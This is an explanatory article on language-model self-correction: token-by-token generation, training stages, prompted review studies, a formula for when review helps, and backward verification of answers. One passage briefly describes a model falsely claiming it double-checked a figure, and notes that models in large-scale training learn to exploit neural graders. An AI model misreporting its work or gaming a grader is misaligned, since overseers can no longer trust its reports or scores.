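# Why chatbots rarely correct their own reasoning, and what training would reward self-checking

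## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what correcting itself would involve

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It uses a language model to write the answers. The model is a neural network whose numerical settings, often billions of them, are learned by training on text. Language models make mistakes in arithmetic and logic, as people do, and people often catch theirs by checking their work. When a model finds and fixes an error in its own output, researchers call it self-correction. Since about 2022, they have tried to get it from already trained models through instructions, and have also tried to train models to do it.

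Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a jacket cost before a 20% discount brought the price down to 80. The model adds 20% of 80, which is 16, and answers 96. But the discount was 20% of the original price, so 80 is four fifths of that price and the correct answer is 100. A model can easily do this calculation, but whether it corrects 96 to 100 without help depends on how it writes and what its training rewarded.

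### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, meaning the user's question plus whatever part of the answer already exists, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A short answer about a jacket takes a few dozen rounds of this. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) gives the rule in symbols. The probability of a text of N tokens is

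P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Researchers call models of this kind autoregressive, and they dominate text generation.

*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as irrevocable, meaning that the model cannot revise a token once the software has drawn it. The token also joins the text on which every later token depends. If the model has just written that it should add 20% to 80, then 96 is a very likely continuation, and a closing sentence that repeats 96 is likely to follow. The model can correct the mistake only by writing more, for instance "Wait, the discount applied to the original price", followed by a new calculation. For that to happen, "Wait" has to come up as a probable next token at a point where most texts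 would end.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that a model that can correct its answer should be able to give the right one the first time. A second look can still help, partly because a finished text holds more information than a half-written one. Gat and colleagues trained a model to predict a token from the text before it, and also from that text plus the one token after it. The error was considerably lower with the extra token.

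A few experimental systems let a model change what it has written. Gat and colleagues built one that redraws tokens within a small window of recent text, and it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on reasoning and coding tests by roughly 10% in relative terms. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trained much smaller models to move a cursor and delete. The training texts included wrong tokens that the writer typed and immediately deleted. After training, the models deleted a needlessly repeated token with a probability of about 0.86 and almost never deleted a correct one. However, they rarely caught a wrong token that looked plausible, as 96 does.

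Diffusion language models are a larger departure. They start from a blanked-out text and fill it in over many passes, so in principle they could overwrite an early mistake. According to *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the standard ones do not do this reliably, because their training scores only the blanks and does not teach them which visible tokens are wrong. Apparently, training also has to teach a model when to overwrite what it has written.

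### What each stage of training shows and scores

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Most companies keep the details private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data and code for every training stage of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

Training begins with next-word prediction. The model processes existing documents, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of them for Olmo 3, and its score at each position depends on how much probability it gave to the token that came next. Most of these documents are finished work whose errors were removed before publication, so a mistake followed by its repair is presumably fairly rare in them. A model at this stage continues texts more than it answers questions. Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 textbook also called the RLHF Book. A large model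 fresh from next-word prediction receives the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with a list of unrelated events and scraps of web pages. A model that has been through the later stages of training gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

Fine-tuning on example answers produces most of that difference. The model now trains on questions paired with good answers, still scored token by token. It learns the form of an answer from these examples, and nearly all of them go straight to the right result, such as dividing 80 by 0.8 to get 100. An example in which the writer reaches 96, doubts it and then arrives at 100 would look like a flaw in the data. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in public datasets for this kind of training. In five ordinary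 datasets, the median example contained none.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human preferences. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model produces outputs and those with high scores become more probable. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices and use it to score the chatbot's output. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, as Ettinger and colleagues did. Either way, the RLHF Book notes, the score applies to the whole response, and the model learns which responses to avoid as well as which to prefer. This training rewards a correction only if raters like how it reads. They presumably prefer an answer that goes straight to 100 over one that first gives 96 and then corrects it. A rater who does not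 do the sum might prefer a confident 96 to both.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is right, not on how the model reached it or on anyone's preferences. Developers set problems with known solutions, and a program compares the model's final number with the solution or runs the model's code against tests. The only examples the model sees in this stage are its own attempts.

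### Reasoning models

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before or within its answer. Older chatbots wrote a few lines of it, often because the user had told them to think step by step. Training with outcome rewards made it much longer.

The best-documented case is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers took a model trained to predict the next word, skipped the training on example answers, and told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They drew 16 attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt for a correct final answer and proper use of the markers, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school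 students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try other methods, which the researchers had not taught it to do. In one attempt partway through training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait" and started again.

So rewarding a model for correct final answers can lead it to produce text that at least looks like checking, even if no one demonstrates checking to it. How often such text changes an answer is a separate question.

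A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of thought before answering, either through reinforcement learning or from the output of another model trained that way. The DeepSeek team made several smaller models the second way. Lambert dates the arrival of reasoning models to the end of 2024, and today's leading chatbots are all of this type. Like earlier models, they cannot erase a token. But their answer comes after the chain of thought, so a model can write 96 in its reasoning, revise it to 100 there, and give the user only the revised number.

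Reasoning models are no longer clearly distinct from other models. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes a long chain of thought, and an Instruct version, which does not. Yet *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) says both went through the same fine-tuning on reasoning examples, because this improved the Instruct version's mathematics and code without lengthening its output. The Instruct version is then trained separately with outcome rewards. Even the last part of training on next-word prediction includes some chains of thought. So although most chatbots up to 2024 are well described as models without reasoning training, many later ones are not. This matters because the best-known evidence that models fail to correct themselves comes from models without that training.

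### Finding the error and repairing it

Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model finding and repairing its own mistake without outside feedback, tools or an answer key. The model must first detect the error, which for the jacket means judging that 96 is wrong or at least doubtful. It must then repair the error by working out that 80 is 80% of the original price, which makes that price 100. A model may be able to do one without the other. It may flag 96 as doubtful but replace it with another wrong number, or it may be able to compute 100 but never flag 96.

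Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting mistakes separately on models from before reasoning training. The models struggled to find logical mistakes even in clear-cut cases, but could generally correct a mistake when told where it was. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) further separates recognising that an answer contains an error from identifying which step is wrong. A model could recognise that 96 is wrong without identifying the step where it took 20% of the wrong price.

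Much of the early optimism about self-correction rested on the idea that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues of the field before reasoning models, concluded that this holds only for certain tasks. One is naming politicians who were born in New York, since the model can check each name separately. Another is writing a sentence that contains five given words. Most questions cannot be divided into parts that are so easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) similarly argues that it makes little sense to ask whether self-correction works in general, because it may work differently for different types of task.

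Experiments also differ in what sets the correction going, and results from one arrangement do not carry over to another.

In the most demanding arrangement, the model corrects itself within one answer, without anyone intervening. After writing 96, it has to continue the same text with a doubt about that number, a diagnosis of the mistake and a new result. Tsui tests this by planting a mistake in the model's half-written answer and letting the model continue from there.

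Other researchers prompt the model to review its answer. Huang and colleagues had the model answer a question, then sent a message telling it to review the answer and report any problems, and then sent another telling it to answer again in light of that report. This is still intrinsic self-correction, since the messages contain no information about whether the answer was right. But they tell the model when to check, which a model working alone has to decide for itself. The request to review may also lead the model to change a correct answer.

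Tools can help a model detect its mistakes. It can run its code and read the error message, or look up a fact with a search engine. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that correction works when such feedback is reliable. But the tool has to fit the mistake. A calculator would confirm that 80 plus 20% of 80 is 96, even if the problem called for a different calculation.

In some early studies, the researchers compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the correction process as soon as the two matched. The model therefore never had to decide whether its answer needed changing, and it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who has the solution doesn't need the model. Gains in these studies are evidence about how well a model can fix wrong answers, but not about whether it can detect them.

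### The argument for paying models to check

One proposal for making models check their work runs as follows.

1. Models rarely check backwards, that is, they rarely reason from their answer back to the facts in the question to see whether the two agree.
2. Training neither shows them such checks nor pays for them.
3. A reward that took in the whole chain of thought, and penalised guessing and deception there, would pay for them.

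In this argument, a guess is an answer that the model states with more confidence than its reasoning supports, such as "the original price was 96" after one hasty step. Deception is a statement that the model's own reasoning or actions contradict. The model would be deceptive if it added that it had double-checked the figure when its chain of thought contained no check.

The claim that models rarely check their reasoning was made about models without reasoning training, and the record of DeepSeek's training gives some reason to doubt that it holds for their successors. The claim about training is also better supported for the older models. Ordinary example answers contain almost no correction, but those written by reasoning models contain a lot. In the two large collections of these that Tsui examined, the median example had 30 and 170 words that signal a change of mind. Outcome rewards do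 not directly reward checking, but a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns the reward.

When DeepSeek trained R1 on general requests, it used a reward that covered the whole chain of thought, but for harmlessness rather than self-checking. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary that the user sees. For mathematics and code, the company chose not to use neural networks to grade answers or steps, because it had found that models in large-scale training learn to exploit such graders. A grader meant to reward honest checking might similarly reward text that only resembles it.

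The argument also assumes that models could check their work if training rewarded it. If a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it will probably accept its answer of 96 when it rechecks it, whatever the reward.

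## How often models correct their own answers, and whether they can judge them

Early 2023 results suggested that models could judge their own answers well enough to improve them. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, then write feedback on it and rewrite it up to four times. The model was guided by a few worked examples and had no further training. Across seven tasks the final outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the first drafts. In a dialogue task, GPT-4's rewritten reply beat its first reply about three times in four.

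Mathematics was the exception, as GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and the older GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its own solutions, although only about 75% of them were right. Even if it approved every right solution, it must also have approved about three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 percentage points.

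Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, let a model attempt the same task several times. After each failure, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong, and it could see its last few notes when it tried again. They reported a 20% improvement on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the method solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. But the method needed a signal that an attempt had failed. For programs, an interpreter ran tests that the model had written. For HotpotQA, the model's answers were compared with the correct ones, and it retried only the questions it had got wrong.

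### Review without the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with the answer key and then without it. As in the three steps described earlier, the model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again. The review instructions included "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model then reviewed and answered once more. With the key, the procedure stopped as soon as the answer was right.

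The table gives the percentage of right answers on two tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems like the one about the jacket, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Review with key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
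| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

Accuracy improved only when the answer key was used. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and neither scored higher after reviewing its answers unaided with any of three prompts. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so its drop after the first review on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, measured on 1,221 questions, is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the wrong options often looking somewhat relevant, so that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

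Random guessing would have produced most of the gain that GPT-3.5 made on CommonSenseQA with the answer key. Each question has five options, and the procedure asked GPT-3.5 to try again only when its choice was wrong. Picking at random among the options not yet ruled out would have raised accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

One round of self-review takes three calls to the model, which could instead produce three separate answers to vote on. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with a debate, in which copies of ChatGPT criticise each other's answers and then answer again. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Voting on just three answers scored 82.5%, while one round of self-review, which uses the same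 number of calls, lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version of the model from 75.9% to 75.1%.

Some other early gains came from poor first instructions. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and review raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, while the feedback prompt asked about missing ones. When they added the requirement to the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any review, and the original review procedure then lowered it to 75.1%.

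Kamoi and colleagues found similar faults in much of the literature. For some tasks, the first-draft prompts in *Self-Refine* contained worked examples with wrong labels, while the review prompts were sound. Studies of harmful text often didn't ask the model to avoid harm in its first draft, then counted the cleaned-up version as self-correction. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major work had shown models correcting themselves on general tasks through prompting alone when researchers had made the first attempt as good as they could. They thought fine-tuning was more promising, although many of the methods they surveyed needed more than 100,000 training examples. A late addition to the survey describes a new trend towards teaching correction by reinforcement learning, and includes OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in it.

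### When a review raises the score

Whether review helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model gets right on the first try, *r* the share of its wrong answers that the review repairs, and *h* the share of its right answers that the review spoils. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so repairs add (1 − *a*)*r* to the accuracy. Spoiled answers take away *ah*. The net effect is

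Δ = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

This is positive only if *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, *a* was 0.955, so to gain accuracy the model had to repair wrong answers at more than about 21 times (0.955/0.045) the rate at which it spoiled right ones. If it spoiled 1% of its right answers, it had to repair over 21% of its wrong ones. If it spoiled 5%, it would lose accuracy even if it repaired every wrong one.

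The formula also limits how many right answers the models could have spoiled in the experiment. GPT-4 lost 4 points in the first round, so it must have changed between 4.2% and 8.9% of its right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many wrong answers it fixed. That is not an extreme error rate for a reviewer, but GPT-4 had so few wrong answers to fix that its accuracy still fell. GPT-3.5 did much worse on CommonSenseQA, where it must have spoiled at least about half of its right answers.

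An answer key sets *h* to zero, so review with a key never hurts. Without a key, the threshold for review to help rises as models improve. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the same formula and points out that it matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. A strong model may gain less from review than a weak one, even if it judges its answers better.

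### Finding an error and fixing it

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to models' inability to "properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". After two rounds on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 had kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. It more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. They argue that asking for a review adds no information about the problem, so it may only pull the model away from the answer it would otherwise have given.

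Tyen and colleagues tested whether language models can find mistakes in written reasoning. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the five, human annotators without special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then asked five models to name that step or to state that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right only 52.9% of the time. Making the models check each step separately helped them find mistakes, but it also led them to report more mistakes in chains that had none.

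To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its reasoning, the researchers gave it the location of the mistake in its own chain of thought. The software cut the chain at that point, had the model write a different step, and let it continue to a new answer. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with between 5% and 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Knowing where the mistake is clearly helps, but the paper's title overstates the result by saying that models "can correct them", since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

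Even this aid can lower accuracy, because a chain of thought can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer, and rewriting it may then make the answer wrong. On the puzzle with swapped objects, the method corrected 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By the formula above, the method lowers accuracy when the model's first-try accuracy is above about 87%.

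*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models miss mistakes because they cannot solve the problems. The models received a wrong solution to a mathematics problem together with a correct one, and had to find the first wrong step. They still struggled, although most of them did very well at solving the grade-school problems in the test themselves. So a model may be able to get the correct answer of 100 for the jacket problem, and have a correct calculation in front of it, yet fail to find the line where someone took 20% of the wrong price.

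Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their own wrong reasoning and the right answer, then had each model write itself a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with its hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and some of that gain might have come from simply trying again. Many hints were too general or made no sense, and longer ones tended to help less. Reasoning models gained no more than the others, though they could use at most 2,048 tokens, which is not much for a model trained to reason at length.

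The researchers had already picked out the wrong answers, so these small models did not have to detect their own errors. They still could not work out why their answers were wrong. At least in small models, then, getting better at judging which answers are wrong would not be enough to correct them.

### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, dispute Huang and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chooses a field. When told to find problems, it responds that snakes also live elsewhere and changes its answer to a tropical forest. When asked only to verify whether the response is the most appropriate one, it keeps the field.

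Their other objection concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. If a model puts a 70% probability on "yes, the answer is right", random sampling will still produce "no" 30% of the time, and the rest of the review follows from that "no". Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CommonSenseQA, raising the temperature made review worse for GPT-3.5 but hardly affected GPT-4, which tended to give its reasons before its verdict.

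With neutral prompts and zero temperature, four models improved slightly on average over several tests. GPT-3.5 rose from 74.8% to 75.9% and GPT-4 from 89.1% to 89.7%, while Mistral and Llama 3.1 each gained about one point. With Huang and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4 fell to 80.5% and Llama 3.1 from 73.8% to 62.1%. Much of the loss in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from the prompts' wording. Temperature can't fully explain the losses, since Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature and both still lost accuracy.

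Liu and colleagues also report much larger gains for the Qwen 2.5 family. The version with 14 billion parameters went from 74.5% on its first try at GSM8K to 88.6% after a second pass. Its first score is oddly low, given that the version with 3 billion parameters got 85.2%. The larger model may have lost points at first for something other than arithmetic, perhaps the format of its answers, which the second pass then fixed.

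So the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A neutral request for review does little harm and adds roughly one correct answer per hundred questions. This is some evidence of a weak ability to self-correct, but voting among three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about six points with the same number of calls.

### Prompted review in 2026

None of the models in the disputes of 2023 and 2024 had reasoning training. Zhang's September 2026 study covers 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several reasoning models. Each model answered and then revised its answers on up to three tests: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether correlations support a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

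The panel's eight reasoning models, from the DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families, show a clearer pattern. All eight lost accuracy on BoolQ, one by nearly 10 points. Seven of the eight gained on GSM8K, as did six of the seven that Zhang tested on Corr2Cause. Starting accuracy cannot explain this. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters started at similar accuracy on BoolQ (88.9%) and GSM8K (87.2%), but it lost 0.8 points on BoolQ and gained 3.1 on GSM8K. One possible explanation is that a model can redo a calculation, while rereading a passage may only bring up reasons for doubt.

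Some of the gains on GSM8K may have come from models finishing reasoning that had been cut off, rather than correcting errors. In the run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus that Zhang checked in detail, the 1,024-token limit cut off 650 of the 1,319 first chains of thought. Something similar may have happened to the DeepSeek models. Many of the ordinary models also had suspiciously low first scores. Qwen2.5-7B got 21.7% on GSM8K in these tests but 83.6% in Liu and colleagues'. The large gains of some ordinary models, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, are therefore poor evidence that they can find errors in reasoning.

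Zhang also tested five wordings of the request on 11 models, using BoolQ. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with the neutral wording, which fits Liu and colleagues' argument.

One result suggests that a model's first answer contains more information about whether it is correct than the review uses. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using features such as the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only the answers the classifier picked. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show for every model that the test questions were kept separate from the training questions.

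*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, reports better results from review. It tests newer models, including commercial ones, on tasks where a second look might help. One is satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding such a setting can be extremely hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. All five models improved on this task, and review removed about two thirds of their errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and that of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a reasoning model, rose from 97% to 100%.

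The next table restates results from both studies in the formula's terms. The first five rows use the counts in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and the last four use Zhang's. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and the table covers only its multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Right at first (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Net change (points) |
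|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | +17.9 |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 50 | 6 | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5 | 17 | 63 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (open answers) | 80.9 | 9 | 0.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35 | 5 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35 | 19 | +25.5 |
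| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48 | 4 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 27 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

A model's accuracy can rise even when it judges its own answers poorly. DeepSeek V3.1 changed nearly two thirds of its right answers on HLE to wrong ones and still gained 6.5 points, because it had so few right answers to lose. Its final score was 20%, which is what random guessing would achieve if every question had five options. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected wrong answers at almost 11 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell slightly. Because it started at 92.5%, it needed a ratio of over 12 to avoid losing accuracy.

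Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the most informative case for current models. When it reviewed its answers to the open questions in BBEH, it changed only about one in 200 right answers to wrong ones, a far lower rate than GPT-4's on GSM8K in 2023. But it corrected fewer than one in ten of its wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a strong model may already have corrected itself while reasoning, which would leave less for a further review to correct. The study did not compare review with majority voting, so it is unclear whether review was the best use of the extra computation.

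Some models also revise without good reason. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when told to reconsider, and its score fell, while the other four models improved.

The gain from review seems to depend most on whether an answer can be checked against something definite. The researchers had two other models rate each kind of task in BBEH for how easy its answers are to verify. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ratings of how much reasoning a task demands correlated at 0.54. Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, tended to gain nothing from review or to get worse.

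## Backward verification, or testing an answer against the question

A word problem usually states facts that an answer can be checked against. In backward verification, the checker assumes that an answer is true, works out what would follow, and compares the result with those facts. Suppose the jacket originally cost 96. A 20% discount would bring the price down to 76.80, but the question gives the sale price as 80, so 96 is wrong. An original price of 100 would give a sale price of 80. No other price would, so here the check also proves that 100 is right.

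Other checks could easily miss the mistake. Someone rereading the steps would find the arithmetic correct and would still have to notice that the percentage applied to a different price. Solving the problem again from scratch may give 96 again. Majority voting removes occasional slips, but 96 still wins if most solutions take 20% of the wrong price. The backward check takes 20% off a known price, which makes that mistake less likely.

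Backward verification also differs from backward chaining, which solves a problem by working back from the goal. The instructions for labelling reasoning steps in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) distinguish the two. A step counts as verification only if it takes a result the model has already computed and tests it against a known condition.

### Hiding a number and recovering it

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, turned the idea into a procedure. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 without reasoning training. For the jacket, the procedure would go like this:

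1. The model writes five solutions, with some randomness, which might give the answers 96 and 100.
2. The model turns each answer into a statement, such as "The jacket originally cost 96."
3. Software adds the statement to the question, replaces one of the question's numbers with X, and asks the model for X. If X stands for the sale price, a correct calculation from 96 gives 76.80, and one from 100 gives 80.
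4. The model makes ten attempts at each hidden number. An answer scores a point whenever the model recovers the original number.
5. The answer with the most points wins.

The procedure hides each number in turn because some numbers don't affect the answer. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earned at the weekend. Nobody can work out the Friday hours from her weekend pay, so a test that hid only the 9 would reject the right answer.

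Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.8% to 65.1%, and five other arithmetic tests improved by 1.1 to 3.6 points. But the 60.8% was for a single solution per question. Majority voting without any backward check reached 78.0%, and using the check to choose between the two most popular answers raised that only to 78.3%. The procedure also made some smaller models less accurate. For questions with no numbers to hide, the researchers asked the model whether all the statements could be true together, which added only 0.4 points on a test of everyday knowledge.

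*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) simplified the procedure and combined it with voting. It replaced the rewriting in step 2, which sometimes introduced mistakes, with a fixed sentence appended to the question. This sentence gives the candidate answer and asks for the unknown number.

In their example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the question asks for the smallest. Of 40 solutions, 24 gave 23 and 16 gave the right answer, 21, so a majority vote would choose wrongly. The researchers then hid the 69. Assuming 21, the model recovered 69 in all ten attempts. Assuming 23, it got 75 every time, since 23 + 25 + 27 = 75. Each answer's final score is proportional to

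√(F × B),

where F is its share of the votes and B is its share of the successful recoveries. For 21 this is √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, and for 23 it is practically zero.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 81.9% with voting alone, 74.9% with Weng and colleagues' method, and 85.1% with the combination. GPT-4 had less room to improve, rising from 94.8% with voting to 95.4% with the combination. Averaged over six tests, the combination beat voting by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.3 points for GPT-4. These gains are small for a lot of extra computation. However, Jiang and colleagues also found that voting had stopped improving with more solutions, so more votes would not have achieved the same gains.

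Both methods only choose among answers the model has already given. In one set of GPT-3.5 results, voting failed on 505 questions, including 211 for which none of the solutions was right. The combination reduced the failures to 451.

Recovering the hidden number is also weaker evidence than it seems. Models recovered it only about twice as often from right answers as from wrong ones, so wrong answers must have passed fairly often. In the jacket problem, this could happen if a model believes the discount was 20% of the sale price. It will look for a number that becomes 96 when increased by 20%, and get the hidden price, 80, from the wrong answer because it has made the same mistake in reverse. The underlying weakness, as *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, is that the verdict in Weng and colleagues' method still comes from the model generating more text.

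### How much a passed check is worth

Take 1,000 answers, each 70% likely to be right, and a check that passes 95% of right answers. Of the 700 right answers, 665 pass. If the check also passes 20% of the 300 wrong ones, then 60 of those get through, and 665 of the 725 passing answers are right. Passing has raised confidence from 70% to about 92%. But if the check passes 90% of wrong answers, 270 of them get through and confidence rises only to about 71%. In general, with *f* as the share of wrong answers that pass,

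P(right | passed) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × *f*).

A failed check is also weaker evidence that an answer is wrong when *f* is high. When *f* is 20%, 35 right answers and 240 wrong ones fail, so a failed answer is probably wrong. When *f* is 90%, 35 right answers and only 30 wrong ones fail, so a system that threw out every failed answer would lose more right answers than wrong ones.

*f* depends largely on whether the checker's errors are independent of the solver's. If the checker solves the problem again and compares results, a wrong answer passes only when the checker reaches the same wrong answer. This would seldom happen if mistakes were random, but it happens almost every time if both misread the question in the same way.

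Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company, and it was also higher between more accurate models, even ones from different companies.

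Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how often models accept wrong solutions. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, passing would raise confidence to 87% in the first case, where *f* was 32%, and to 73% in the second, where *f* was 83%.

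The difference probably comes partly from the kind of mistake, since weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model's early mistake tends to run consistently through the rest of the solution. Zhou and colleagues also found that the checking models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a right answer.

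A backward check could make a checker's errors more independent without a second model, because it uses a different calculation. *SVSR* (2026), a study of models that reason about images as well as text, provides some support for this. Models that checked an answer by solving the problem again strongly tended to confirm it. Trying to derive a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but was less accurate overall.

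### Models that check themselves, their relatives and strangers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models on nine tasks. Each checking model received a problem and an answer, reasoned about them with no prescribed method, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, the gain is 22 points when 20% of wrong answers pass and 1 point when 90% do. Verifier gain estimates how much a system would improve if it kept drawing answers until one passed, and it predicted the results well when the researchers built such systems with a limit of ten draws.

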